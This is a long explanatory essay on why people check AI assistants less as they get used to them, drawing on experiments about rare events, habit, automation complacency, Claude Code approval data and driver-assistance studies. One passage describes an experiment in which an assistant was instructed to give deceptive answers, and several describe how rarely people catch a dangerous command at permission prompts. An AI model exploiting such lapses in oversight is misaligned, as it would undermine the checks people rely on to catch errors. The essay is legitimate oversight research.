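### What a clean record can rule out

A long run of clean checks is a good reason to check less. The lower the error rate a user wants to rule out, the longer the run must be. If the error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean checks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, which is the basis for the *rule of three*: after *n* clean checks, the user can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

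She therefore needs about 180 clean checks, or nine hours of checking, to rule out her break-even rate of 1/60. In the earlier example she stopped after 41 clean checks, which rule out only error rates above about 7%. Ten clean checks rule out only rates above 26% (the rule of three would give 30%, but it is too rough for so few cases).

She can reasonably stop before she is 95% confident if she expects further checks to take more time than they save. But 41 clean checks don't prove that the assistant is good enough to leave unchecked. The rule also assumes that her checks catch every error. If they catch half, 180 clean checks rule out only error rates above 1/30.

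### Judging by a few cases

Few people keep a count of their checks. Someone who relies on memory may judge the assistant by the last ten or so cases. At an error rate of 2%, ten cases contain no error 82% of the time. Most of the remaining samples contain one error, which makes the error rate look like 10%, five times the true rate.

A user who stops checking after ten clean results in a row will stop very early. This takes about 11 checks on average if the assistant is wrong 2% of the time, and still only about 19 if it is wrong 10% of the time. The user may well have found an error or two before then, but those errors are no longer among the ten cases the user remembers.

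Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, asked 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles. Half of the students read the payoffs and their probabilities. The other half had to discover them by pressing two buttons, as often as they liked, to see what each one paid before choosing one to play for real money.

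One of the six choices closely resembles the decision whether to check. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points, like the effort of checking, or take a 10% chance of losing 32, like the risk of an uncaught error. The certain loss was slightly better, because the gamble lost 3.2 points on average. Of the students who had read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had learned by pressing the buttons.

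The students who pressed buttons made a median of only 15 presses per choice, counting both buttons. Across the six choices, 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would suggest. In the choice between losses, all 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected.

Small samples are accurate on average, but more people see a rare event too seldom than too often. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of the rare outcome. Each person should expect to see it twice, but about 392 see it once or never, and about 323 see it three or more times. These errors balance out in the average, but each person has only their own sample to judge from.

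Recent cases also seem to influence choices more than earlier ones. When Hertwig and colleagues split each student's presses into an earlier and a later half, the later half correctly predicted 75% of final choices and the earlier half only 59%. This could lead people to underweight rare events even after a large sample, since a rare event is unlikely to have happened recently.

Researchers disagree about how much the small samples explain. Fox and Hadar attributed the difference between reading and experiencing the odds to sampling error, according to *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013). On that view, the students reacted sensibly to unrepresentative samples. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error doesn't fully explain why people give rare events too little weight. If they are right, even a user with a perfectly representative record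 of an aid's errors could take too little notice of them.

Hertwig and colleagues suggest that the same difference can lead doctors and parents to disagree about a vaccine. Parents may read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after it, while few doctors have seen this happen. Similarly, a new user who has just read about fabricated citations may check every reference, while a colleague who has used the same assistant for a year without seeing one may check none. Either could be wrong about how often the assistant fabricates citations.

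### Checks that bring no reward

Psychologists call the decline of a learned action after its reward stops *extinction*. If the reward for checking is finding an error, a run of checks without one could weaken the habit, even in someone who still believes the aid makes mistakes.

In many laboratory experiments, people and animals give up an action more slowly if it was rewarded only some of the time than if it was rewarded every time (the *partial-reinforcement extinction effect*). Checking an aid that rarely errs is rewarded only occasionally, so perhaps it should persist rather than fade.

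Hochman and Erev (2013), in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, found that this persistence was real but small. They asked 24 students to choose repeatedly between two buttons, one of which always gave 8 points. For the first 100 choices, the other button averaged 9 points. It gave some students 9 every time, and gave the others 17 about half the time and 1 otherwise. For the next 100 choices, it gave everyone only 1 point.

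| How often students chose the changing button | Steady reward | Uneven reward |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 choices, when it was the better one | 92% | 68% |
| Next 100 choices, when it was the worse one | 3% | 6% |
| All 200 choices | 48% | 36% |

Uneven rewards made students slightly slower to give up the button when it stopped giving rewards, but those students had chosen it much less often while it was worth choosing. The second effect was far larger and is more worrying for checking. People may skip checks that are worthwhile on average because any one check usually brings no benefit.

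A further experiment with 49 students showed that the result depends on how attractive the alternative is. When the alternative paid 5 points, uneven rewards lowered the rewarded option's overall share of choices from 50% to 34%. When the alternative paid 2 points, uneven rewards raised that share from 51% to 58%. Hochman and Erev apply this to a factory where a supervisor rewards workers for testing each unit. Rewarding only some of the tests can work if a test is quick and skipping it saves little effort, but would probably backfire if the test is demanding.

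In their explanation of the persistence, extinction also depends partly on small samples. Their model assumes that people look back at earlier occasions when the previous four results matched the latest four, and repeat whatever worked best then. Students with a steady reward had never seen four poor results in a row, so such a run was a sign that something had changed. Students with uneven rewards had already seen one about six times in the first 100 choices, and a good result had sometimes followed.

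At an error rate of 2%, the analyst will find no errors in four checks in a row 92% of the time. When she thinks back to similar occasions, she will mostly, and perhaps only, remember checks that found nothing.

Her situation is worse than the students' in one respect, because she learns nothing from a check she skips, whereas they saw after each choice what the other button would have paid.

### Reminders that people stop noticing

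Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring, whatever the consequences. For example, people stop noticing a clock's ticking even though they gain nothing by ignoring it.

Someone who sees the same computer security warning before every download may close it without reading it. Users could likewise stop noticing a reminder under every answer that the assistant can make mistakes, though they might still agree with it if asked.

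People can also ignore a warning because they have learned that it is seldom useful. If a reminder to check appears with every output and 2% of outputs are wrong, 49 out of 50 reminders accompany a correct output. Changing the reminder's colour or layout, but not when it appears, could help distinguish this explanation from habituation. Users who had habituated should notice the reminder again, while those who had learned to disregard it might read it and still not check.

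Habituation can also make people check less carefully while they appear to check just as often. A clerk who must tick a box marked "verified" for every invoice may keep ticking it long after she has stopped comparing the figures, and her employer's records would still show that she checked every invoice.

### Errors missed during a check

Rare errors are also easier to miss when someone does look. In visual search tasks, such as checking X-rays of suitcases for weapons, people tend to miss a larger share of the targets when few images contain one. Researchers call this the *prevalence effect*. People may end a search sooner when they expect to find nothing, and they may want stronger evidence before they report a target.

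Wanting stronger evidence before investigating an output can be sensible. Suppose the analyst scores each output by how suspicious it looks to her and investigates any that score above some threshold. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and they average 0 for correct outputs and 2 for wrong ones.

If half of the outputs were wrong, and a missed error were as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold would be 1, and she would catch 84% of the errors. If only 2% were wrong, the best threshold would rise to about 2.9, and she would catch just 17%. A lower threshold would catch more errors, but it would add even more false alarms, so she would make more mistakes overall.

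But a missed error and a false alarm are rarely equally bad. If a missed error loses her 180 minutes and a false alarm only 3, the best threshold is about 0.9, even at an error rate of 2%, and she should catch about 86% of the errors. She would then be wrong to become less suspicious because errors are rare.

It could also make her checks less effective, to the point where they are no longer worthwhile. At an error rate of 2%, a three-minute check is worthwhile only if it catches at least 83% of the errors. If she starts to skim because she expects to find nothing, she will find even less, and may conclude that checking was a waste of time. She would be right about skimming, but a careful check would still be worth the time.

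### Monitoring alongside other work

Laboratory experiments on monitoring show more directly how attention to automation declines. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system was supposed to detect malfunctions. The system missed some, and participants had to notice those themselves.

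For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the first group was substantially worse than the second at detecting the system's failures.

Rare failures can't be the whole explanation, because some of the people whose automation had constant reliability used a system that failed often. Merritt and colleagues, describing the same experiment, say that complacency was greatest when reliability was both high and constant. Part of the difference might come from people updating correctly, since an aid's past record is less informative when its reliability keeps changing, and people then have more reason to keep checking. The periods of low reliability also regularly reminded people with changing reliability that the automation could fail.

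When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. They had the same opportunity to learn that the system was usually right, so believing it is reliable doesn't seem to be enough to stop people from checking it. The break-even rule may explain why. People with nothing else to do give up almost nothing by glancing at the automation, so checking is worthwhile even if failures are extremely rare, whereas people who are also steering have to take attention away from it to check.

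Merritt and colleagues also report that people who missed automation failures looked at the relevant part of the screen less than people who noticed them. But two attempts to fix this by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen failed. People can still be thinking about another task, such as managing fuel, when the display is directly in front of them.

Participants in these experiments usually see several failures, unlike most users of a very reliable aid. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, therefore made the automation fail only once. One group did all three flight tasks, another did only the monitoring, and a third did a simple task of watching for a visual signal. People who did all three tasks were worse at noticing the automation's failure than at noticing engine malfunctions under manual control.

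Molloy and Parasuraman also varied when the failure happened. Among people doing all three tasks at once, more noticed it in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. People who only monitored the engines noticed it equally often in both periods. But people with the simple watching task also noticed it less often later, so attention can decline without extra workload. Boredom might have played a part, since the simple task presumably gave them the least to think about.

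These sessions lasted half an hour, so they show how attention can drift during a single sitting, but not whether someone still checks an assistant after using it every working day for six months.

### How neglect reinforces itself

Skipping a check also rewards people by saving them time. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, describes a loop in which a person pays less attention to the automation, nothing bad happens, and this encourages them to pay even less attention next time.

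The loop is strongest when errors are both rare and hard to see. If the analyst's assistant is wrong 2% of the time and she eventually learns of one in ten uncaught errors, only one skipped check in 500 leads to an error she learns about. If she skips 100 checks, she has an 82% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. She would save five hours but lose, on average, six hours to two missed errors, and she would probably know only about the time she saved.

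The same loop can lead to the right behaviour. If the assistant is wrong only 1% of the time, she is right to keep skipping checks, but this feels much the same to her as when skipping them is a mistake.

### Asking an AI about videos

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) followed what people did as they became used to an AI assistant, though for only about 20 minutes. In the experiment, 917 people each answered three rounds of three questions about news and history videos, which lasted either under a minute or between one and five minutes. Some people could only watch the videos, while others could also ask an assistant that had access to them.

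The assistant, which ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, was right between 84% and 97% of the time in the first two rounds. In the third, it still tried to help some participants but followed instructions to give others plausible but false answers. About nine in ten of its answers to this second group were wrong.

The table shows how often people answered after only asking the AI, and how often they asked it and then watched the part of the video that contained the answer.

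| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Asked the AI only** | | | |
| Short videos, helpful throughout | 22.4% | 37.6% | 42.3% |
| Short videos, deceptive in round 3 | 30.5% | 42.8% | 39.7% |
| Long videos, helpful throughout | 36.7% | 50.2% | 58.8% |
| Long videos, deceptive in round 3 | 38.4% | 53.6% | 51.3% |
| **Asked the AI, then watched** | | | |
| Short videos, helpful throughout | 11.1% | 8.3% | 7.9% |
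| Short videos, deceptive in round 3 | 7.3% | 8.8% | 15.7% |
| Long videos, helpful throughout | 8.8% | 11.7% | 9.9% |
| Long videos, deceptive in round 3 | 13.3% | 10.7% | 13.8% |

People with a helpful assistant came to rely on it alone much more often. Tiredness probably explains little of this, because people without an assistant watched the relevant part of the video almost as often in the last round as in the first. Their rate fell by only one percentage point for short videos and three for long ones.

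When the assistant started giving false answers, direct reliance on it stopped rising and checking increased. The evidence for more checking is stronger for short videos, where the checking rate almost doubled between rounds 2 and 3. For long videos, the rate only returned to its round 1 level. Even the short-video result is somewhat uncertain, because the two groups already differed by almost four points in round 1, when both had a helpful assistant.

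Participants also lost much of the time the assistant had been saving them. In the third round, those with a helpful assistant were 15% faster on short videos and 37% faster on long ones than people without an assistant. Those with the deceptive assistant were 1.5% slower on short videos and 24% faster on long ones. Møller and colleagues suggest that some people became suspicious and spent the extra time verifying answers.

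Most people did not verify the assistant's answers. When the assistant was deceptive, those who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video answered only about 20% of questions correctly. Their confidence remained high, and average confidence was around 4.5 out of 5 in every condition. Checking did increase, so implausible answers can interrupt its decline, but only for a minority of people.

The experiment can't show which process caused the rise in direct reliance. Participants may have updated their beliefs about the assistant's accuracy, tired of watching videos that confirmed its answers, or learned how convenient the assistant was. But correct updating alone wouldn't justify much confidence. Even someone who had checked all six of the assistant's answers in the first two rounds and found them correct could have ruled out only error rates above about 39%.

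### When less checking is too little

Neville Moray, a human-factors researcher, argued that a decline in monitoring should be called complacency only if people check less often than is optimal. Even an optimal observer can't look at several displays at once.

The gambling experiments come closest to meeting this standard, because the payoffs determine the best choice. In Hertwig and colleagues' choice between losses, most of the students who learned from experience took the worse option, though it was worse by only 0.2 points on average. In Hochman and Erev's experiment, students with uneven rewards chose the better button too rarely in the first 100 choices. They were also wrong to persist afterwards, when they were giving up 8 points to get 1. By the same reasoning, someone who keeps checking an aid that has become reliable enough may be wasting their time, although none of these experiments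 involved monitoring.

The monitoring experiments measured how many failures people noticed and compared one condition with another. Parasuraman and colleagues showed that people detected failures very well when they had nothing else to do, but their detection rate in that condition isn't the optimal rate for someone who also has to steer. Molloy and Parasuraman's comparisons don't establish an optimal rate either. Applying Moray's standard requires a further calculation, such as the sampling model described earlier. By that model, monitoring was inefficient but improved with time.

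The video experiment doesn't meet the standard either, and its figures suggest that skipping the video was often reasonable. When the assistant was helpful, people who hadn't watched the relevant part were right 5 percentage points less often on short videos and 8 points less often on long ones. If watching a short video took an extra minute and accounted for the whole difference, watching would be worthwhile only if a correct answer was worth about 19 minutes of a person's time. Few people would spend that long on a fact about the Olympic torch, but a journalist about to publish it might.

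Whether people with the deceptive assistant checked too little depends on whether they are judged by what they knew or by what was true. In hindsight, they should have watched every video, since those who watched the relevant part of a long video were right about 81% of the time. But they weren't told that the assistant had changed, and until then it had been right more than 90% of the time. An optimal observer with the same information would also have skipped some videos and got some answers wrong.

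## Which checking habits last in long-term use

So far the analyst has decided separately for each output whether a check is worth three minutes. Someone who has used an assistant every working day for a year probably doesn't think about it that carefully. Whether she still checks may depend more on habit than on what she believes about the error rate.

### What makes a check a habit

Psychologists use the word "habit" more narrowly than most people, who use it for anything a person does often. Wood and Rünger (2016), in *Psychology of Habit*, describe habits as automatic responses that people learn by repeating an action in the same setting. By definition, a recurring cue, such as a place or the previous step in a sequence, sets off the response, and the response is fairly insensitive to short-term changes in the person's goals and the action's results.

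They illustrate both features with a study of cinema-goers. At the cinema, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn there ate more than people with a weak habit, even when the popcorn was stale and they disliked it. People with the same strong habit ate little of the stale popcorn when they watched music videos in a campus meeting room, where the usual cue was absent.

A habit can also override what people know. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) give the example of a professor who heads for the door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. Similarly, an analyst might open a company's accounts to check a figure and only then remember that a colleague had already checked it.

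By this definition, frequent checking is not necessarily a habit. A user who checks every output because she has decided it is worth the effort would stop if it no longer were, while a user with a habit would continue, at least for a time. Laboratory tests of habit use this difference. In one kind of experiment, people eat a food until they want no more of it, and those with extensive training still choose it when they see the familiar image. Some researchers consider such tests too narrow for everyday habits, but a similar test of checking would be easy to run. An employer could tell users that a second person now verifies every figure, and see who still opens the accounts.

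### Checks that follow a step and checks that follow a doubt

Suppose one analyst opens the accounts every time she is about to paste a figure from the assistant into a report, and another opens them only when a figure looks odd. If each handles 20 figures a day, the first has 100 cues to check in a five-day week. The second has only five if 5% of figures look odd, and she may have fewer over time, because repeatedly finding the assistant right gives her less reason to think a figure looks odd.

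Checking when in doubt also requires a decision, and making decisions seems to interfere with forming habits. Wood and Rünger cite an experiment in which the more people planned ahead and based their choices on the value and probability of the outcomes, the less they formed habits. Users have to choose this way to follow the break-even rule. Someone who weighs up each check may therefore make better decisions when she has time, but have no habit to fall back on when she is busy. Stress and distraction make people rely more on habit, so a deadline should disrupt a check less if it is part of a fixed step.

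When errors are rare, checks built into a fixed step of the work should outlast checks people make when they doubt the aid. A fixed check that never finds an error could still fade because nothing reinforces it (extinction), but more slowly.

This prediction is more convincing for old checking habits than for new ones. Animals form habits most readily when a reward becomes available only after some time has passed, so responding faster doesn't earn more. But checking twice as often finds about twice as many errors. A good assistant also makes few errors to find in the first weeks, when a habit would have to form. A bookkeeper who reconciled the accounts every month before she had any software will probably keep doing so, but it is less clear that a new user of an AI assistant would ever start checking.

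No long-term study of automated aids appears to have tested the prediction directly by giving some users a fixed check, leaving others to check when they felt doubtful, and following both groups for months. The closest support comes from a meta-analysis of 64 studies of other behaviour, described by Wood and Rünger. People's intentions predicted occasional actions, such as getting a flu jab, better than actions they could repeat regularly, such as wearing a seat belt. People seemed to keep up the regular actions without relying much on intentions. But checking a figure takes three minutes of attention, while fastening a seat belt takes a couple of seconds and no thought.

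The popcorn study also suggests that a check tied to a fixed step may lapse when that step disappears. If the analyst's employer moves the assistant from a chat window into her spreadsheet, figures may appear directly in the cells. She would no longer paste anything, so she would lose her cue to check, and she might stop checking even though she trusts the assistant no more than before.

If the assistant becomes reliable enough to leave unchecked, users who keep checking it waste time. But if it gets worse, they can notice, while users who have stopped checking might not.

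### Going through the motions

Only some parts of a check easily become habits. Opening the accounts, scrolling to the right page and clicking "verified" are much the same every time, but comparing two numbers requires attention to the case at hand. Like the clerk who keeps ticking her box, a person can therefore go through a check every time and still catch few errors.

An empty check is worse than no check because it takes time and can mislead people. At 20 seconds per output, checking 1,000 outputs this way takes more than five hours and catches nothing. Colleagues may rely on those outputs because they think somebody has checked them, and the person doing the checks may think so too. Wood and Rünger report that people tend to infer from doing something often that they meant to do it, so someone who opens the accounts 100 times a week could sincerely describe herself as a careful checker.

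Some checks are harder than others to turn into an empty routine. A bookkeeper can't finish a reconciliation until two totals agree, so a missing payment stops her whether or not she is paying much attention. But she can tick a box marked "verified" without checking anything.

Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* about a system that helps researchers write literature reviews and stops at set points for a person to approve its work. They argue that a checkpoint people accept without scrutiny gives only the appearance of oversight. In their survey, 22 of 63 people said after briefly using the system that they would trust its summaries and reports without additional checking. These answers don't show what people would actually do after many checkpoints.

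### Chatbot users who say they always check

Many regular chatbot users describe checking as a routine. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 chatbot users, about two-thirds of whom used one every day. In the survey, 67.3% agreed that they double-checked a chatbot's information before acting on it, while only 36.6% agreed that they generally trusted its answers. The two responses were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. One participant wrote that they usually trusted the chatbot's response when they had given it all the necessary data, but that they "always check the response".

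Pyae concludes that people check chatbot answers in everyday use as a routine, like proofreading, and not because they distrust the chatbot. If so, making chatbots more trustworthy would not by itself make people check less, and designers should try to make checking easier.

The correlation is less certain than it looks. Five participants gave the same response to all ten rating questions, which suggests that they weren't reading the questions. Without them, the correlation was −0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.04. That interval is still compatible with no relation, but also with a modest tendency for people who trust chatbots more to check them less. Measuring trust and checking with one question each makes any real relation harder to detect.

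The question about trust was also very general, while participants' doubts were often specific, such as invented references and mistakes in mathematics. One participant said that such mistakes were why they always rechecked final results. When asked what they always verified, 68.0% chose factual content and 51.6% chose numbers, but only 36.6% chose creative ideas. Someone might check every number because they distrust only the chatbot's arithmetic, which a question about general trust wouldn't detect, or out of habit, with numbers as the cue. The survey data can't distinguish these explanations because participants weren't asked what prompted a check or whether they would keep checking if it stopped being useful.

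Another survey, of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, found that checking does go along with bad experiences (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025, *Alignment Debt*). Among people who reported problems such as unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified outputs, compared with 80.8% of the others. Most people therefore said they checked even if they hadn't reported these problems. Bad answers may have led people to check, but people who check more will also find more bad answers.

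In both surveys, participants reported their own checking, and nobody observed it. They may have exaggerated how much they check because it sounds responsible, or counted a quick glance as a check. Participants also answered only once, so the surveys can't show that a habit lasts. Pyae's participants were mostly students, many of them in computing or engineering, so they may have found checking easier than most people do.

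### Three surveys over six months

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and staff at a German technical university over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share using AI daily rose from 52.4% in the first survey to 95.7% in the third, and the share using it for problems they considered difficult rose from 52.4% to 73.9%.

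The researchers asked whether people felt able to check whether an answer was correct.

| Said they could check answers to | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple problems | 100.0% | 94.3% | 86.4% |
| Difficult problems | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Complex problems | 65.0% | 72.7% | 59.1% |

Hümmer and colleagues suggest that people may have been handing over harder problems while losing confidence that they could evaluate the results. This would matter for checking habits because people can keep checking without being able to recognise errors. But the survey didn't measure how often anyone checked, and people's confidence in their ability to check answers may not match their actual ability. Lower confidence might even be an improvement if people were overconfident at first.

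The decline may not be real, either. People dropped out and others joined between waves, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%. With about 22 people answering in the last wave, each person accounts for almost five percentage points. The researchers treated the study as a pilot and did no statistical tests.

Participants also described the order in which they worked on hard problems. By the third wave, the most common sequence was to think, search the internet, ask ChatGPT and then process the result further, and its share had risen from 14.3% to 39.1%. The search provides independent evidence, but it comes before ChatGPT's answer, and there is no evidence that people went back to compare the two. Nobody in the first wave reported a sequence with a search straight after ChatGPT's answer, but three people (13.0%) did in the third.

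### What experienced users of Claude Code do

Records of behaviour avoid some of these problems. Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. At the time of the study, it asked users to approve each action unless they chose to approve everything automatically. Users could also interrupt it while it was working.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

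The rise in auto-approval could mean that people check less as they get used to the agent. They stop looking at individual commands and let the agent finish undisturbed in about nine turns out of ten. The rise in interruptions may come from experienced users giving the agent harder tasks, which would need more human input even if the users were no more vigilant.

Anthropic favours another explanation, that experienced users have changed how they supervise. New users can object to an action when the agent asks for approval, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, they now check when it matters instead of checking every action. This suits software work, where users can test the result and compare versions before releasing anything.

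Users' reasons for interrupting fit both accounts. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, classified by Claude, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% when users already had enough help to continue alone. The published breakdown doesn't separate users by experience, but if the 32% share applied to everyone, interruptions to supply context or corrections would rise from 1.6% of turns among new users to 2.9% among experienced ones. Most interruptions would still have other purposes.

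To decide between the two readings, researchers would need to know how many errors users missed. Suppose that experienced users complete 1,000 turns, 40 of which contain a serious error, and interrupt 90 times. These invented figures show how the same interruption rate could conceal opposite results:

| | Interruptions | Serious errors stopped | Serious errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking has moved to where it matters | 90 | 32 | 8 |
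| Checking has declined | 90 | 8 | 32 |

Anthropic's data cover the first column but not the other two. Researchers would also have to compare new and experienced users on similar tasks, because harder tasks probably contain more errors. Even then, missing a few more errors might be reasonable if it saves many hours of approvals.

Anthropic's internal data are ambiguous in the same way. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People may have intervened less because there was less to correct, or because they were checking less closely.

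It's also uncertain how much individual users changed. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the results appeared in February must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to approve everything from the start. Others may have always disliked approving each action and only later found the setting. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may come from people adjusting the product to suit preferences like these.

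### How much approval catches

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how often people miss a dangerous action when they approve actions one at a time. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and responded to permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

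These approvals are a fixed step, because the user must respond to a prompt before continuing. The testers kept responding for the whole session, but they caught few of the dangerous commands. This may be because users are rewarded for clicking "approve" whether or not they have read the command, since the work continues either way, so any habit they form is likely to be clicking rather than reading.

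The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users because they were working in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most of these prompts with an automated reviewer. A 13.6% detection rate is still poor, but the rate could be higher among people protecting their own work.

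In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click by reflex, but a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't accept everything. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, since it can be safe and still not what they want.

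By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off at least some permission prompts, either by using a mode that skips permission checks or by telling Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips checks. A fixed checking step can't outlast the checking that people do when they have doubts if they can switch the step off and find it annoying enough to do so.

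If approvals catch only about one dangerous command in seven, experienced users who turn them off lose less protection than it might seem. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each click takes five seconds. Users would spend about ten hours clicking for every dangerous command they stopped. That could be worthwhile for a company's main database, but hardly for a folder of drafts. This makes Anthropic's more favourable reading of the earlier data more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because there is no matching figure for how many dangerous commands experienced users stop by watching and interrupting.

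### Drivers and attention reminders

Cars with partial automation steer and control their speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Some remind drivers to pay attention, which makes them a useful comparison with permission prompts. Reuters' *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (September 2024) describes two studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, that each followed drivers for a month.

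In the first, run with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab, 29 people drove Volvos with a system called Pilot Assist. They were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do similar things while using it than while driving unassisted, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. Of the three groups, each with a different version of the software, two were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first, according to CarExpert's *study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction*. The third group had updated attention reminders, yet its drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month.

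The first two groups fit the idea that monitoring fades as people get used to an aid, but the third doesn't, because its drivers paid little attention from the start. The researchers couldn't say whether the software explained the differences between groups. Each group had about ten drivers, so a few unusual people could have produced those differences.

The second study followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla with Autopilot. They covered over 12,000 miles and received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. CBT News reports that they typically responded within about three seconds by briefly touching the steering wheel, enough to stop the warning from escalating.

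Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders increased by 26%, while escalated warnings fell by 64%, according to Quartz. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel sooner after a warning ended. Together, these changes suggest that drivers had learned how to keep warnings from escalating rather than become more attentive. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that people who learn that attention means "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do that.

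The reminders are an imperfect measure of inattention. About half of them came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. A driver could therefore watch the road carefully and still get a reminder, or look at a phone and avoid one by nudging the wheel at the right time.

Nudging the wheel resembles a habit, with the reminder as its cue and the end of the warning as its reward. But nobody tested whether drivers would keep nudging when it no longer had any effect, so it is unknown whether this was a habit. A month is also short compared with the years people own a car.

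The Volvo study still gives clearer evidence of poor monitoring than the Claude Code data do, because a driver who is looking at a phone isn't watching the road, even if their hands are on the wheel. A programmer who doesn't interrupt an agent may be following its work closely and finding nothing to correct.

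## Showing users how the aid has performed

When users get little natural feedback, a designer can supply some of the evidence they would otherwise have to get from their own checks, for example by tracking the aid's accuracy for them or by planting errors for them to find. These designs address different problems.

| Design | What the user sees | What it repairs | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
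| Running total | The aid's results so far, perhaps beside the user's own | Attributability, and the limits of memory | Someone still has to discover the outcomes |
| Reasons for errors | Why the aid sometimes fails | Part of attributability | Hidden and late outcomes |
| Failures in training | The aid making mistakes before real work starts | All three, but only during training | Hidden errors in later work |
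| Outcome follow-up | What finally happened in past cases | Observability | Delay |
| Planted errors | Whether the user caught a known mistake | All three, for the planted errors | The aid's real errors stay hidden |

### Running totals

In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues asked 609 people to run an imaginary bread shop. Each day they ordered loaves before knowing the demand, which varied at random. For 30 rounds, most could keep their own order or switch to one an AI recommended. One group also saw the AI's total profit beside their own.

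This display makes it easier to tell whether results come from the orders or from luck. On a single day, unusual demand can make a good order look bad. Over many days the luck tends to even out, and both totals depend on the same demand, so a lasting gap between them must come from the orders.

People who saw the totals rated their trust in the AI at 4.84 out of 7, compared with 4.09 for people who had the same AI with no totals and no explanation of how it worked. But they followed its recommendations in only slightly more rounds, 48% compared with 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants would have earned about 10% more on average by always taking the AI's advice, and only 52 of the 609 earned more than it did.

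The comparison is weaker because the researchers recruited the group with totals about four months after the others. Use of the AI also grew faster from round to round in this group, but grew almost as fast among people who had instead read about the reasoning behind its recommendations.

Altintas and colleagues suspect that many participants judged the AI by how well it predicted the next day's demand, although it was meant to maximise long-run profit. In the harder version of the task, demand could range from 50 to 950 loaves, so even the best order would usually look like a bad forecast. Participants in that version trusted the AI one point less than those with steadier demand, yet they followed it more often (48% of rounds against 38%), perhaps because they trusted their own guesses even less.

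### When feedback leaves beliefs unchanged

A more basic difficulty is that people's reported beliefs often don't change after they see a result. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each did 30 tasks with an AI, on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After every task, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. Their estimate did not change in 67.3% of cases, and it changed by less than five points in 76.4%, a figure that includes the cases with no change.

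An unchanged estimate doesn't prove that someone learned nothing. The researchers' benchmark for a sensible estimate, after *c* correct answers and *f* wrong ones, was

(*Sp*₀ + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*),

where *p*₀ is the person's starting estimate and *S* is how firmly they hold it, expressed as a number of earlier answers. Someone who starts at 70% with *S* = 10 should move to about 73% after one correct answer, or 64% after one wrong one. If she rounds to the nearest ten, she will still report 70% after the correct answer. She may have learned what she should have and simply not thought it worth moving the slider.

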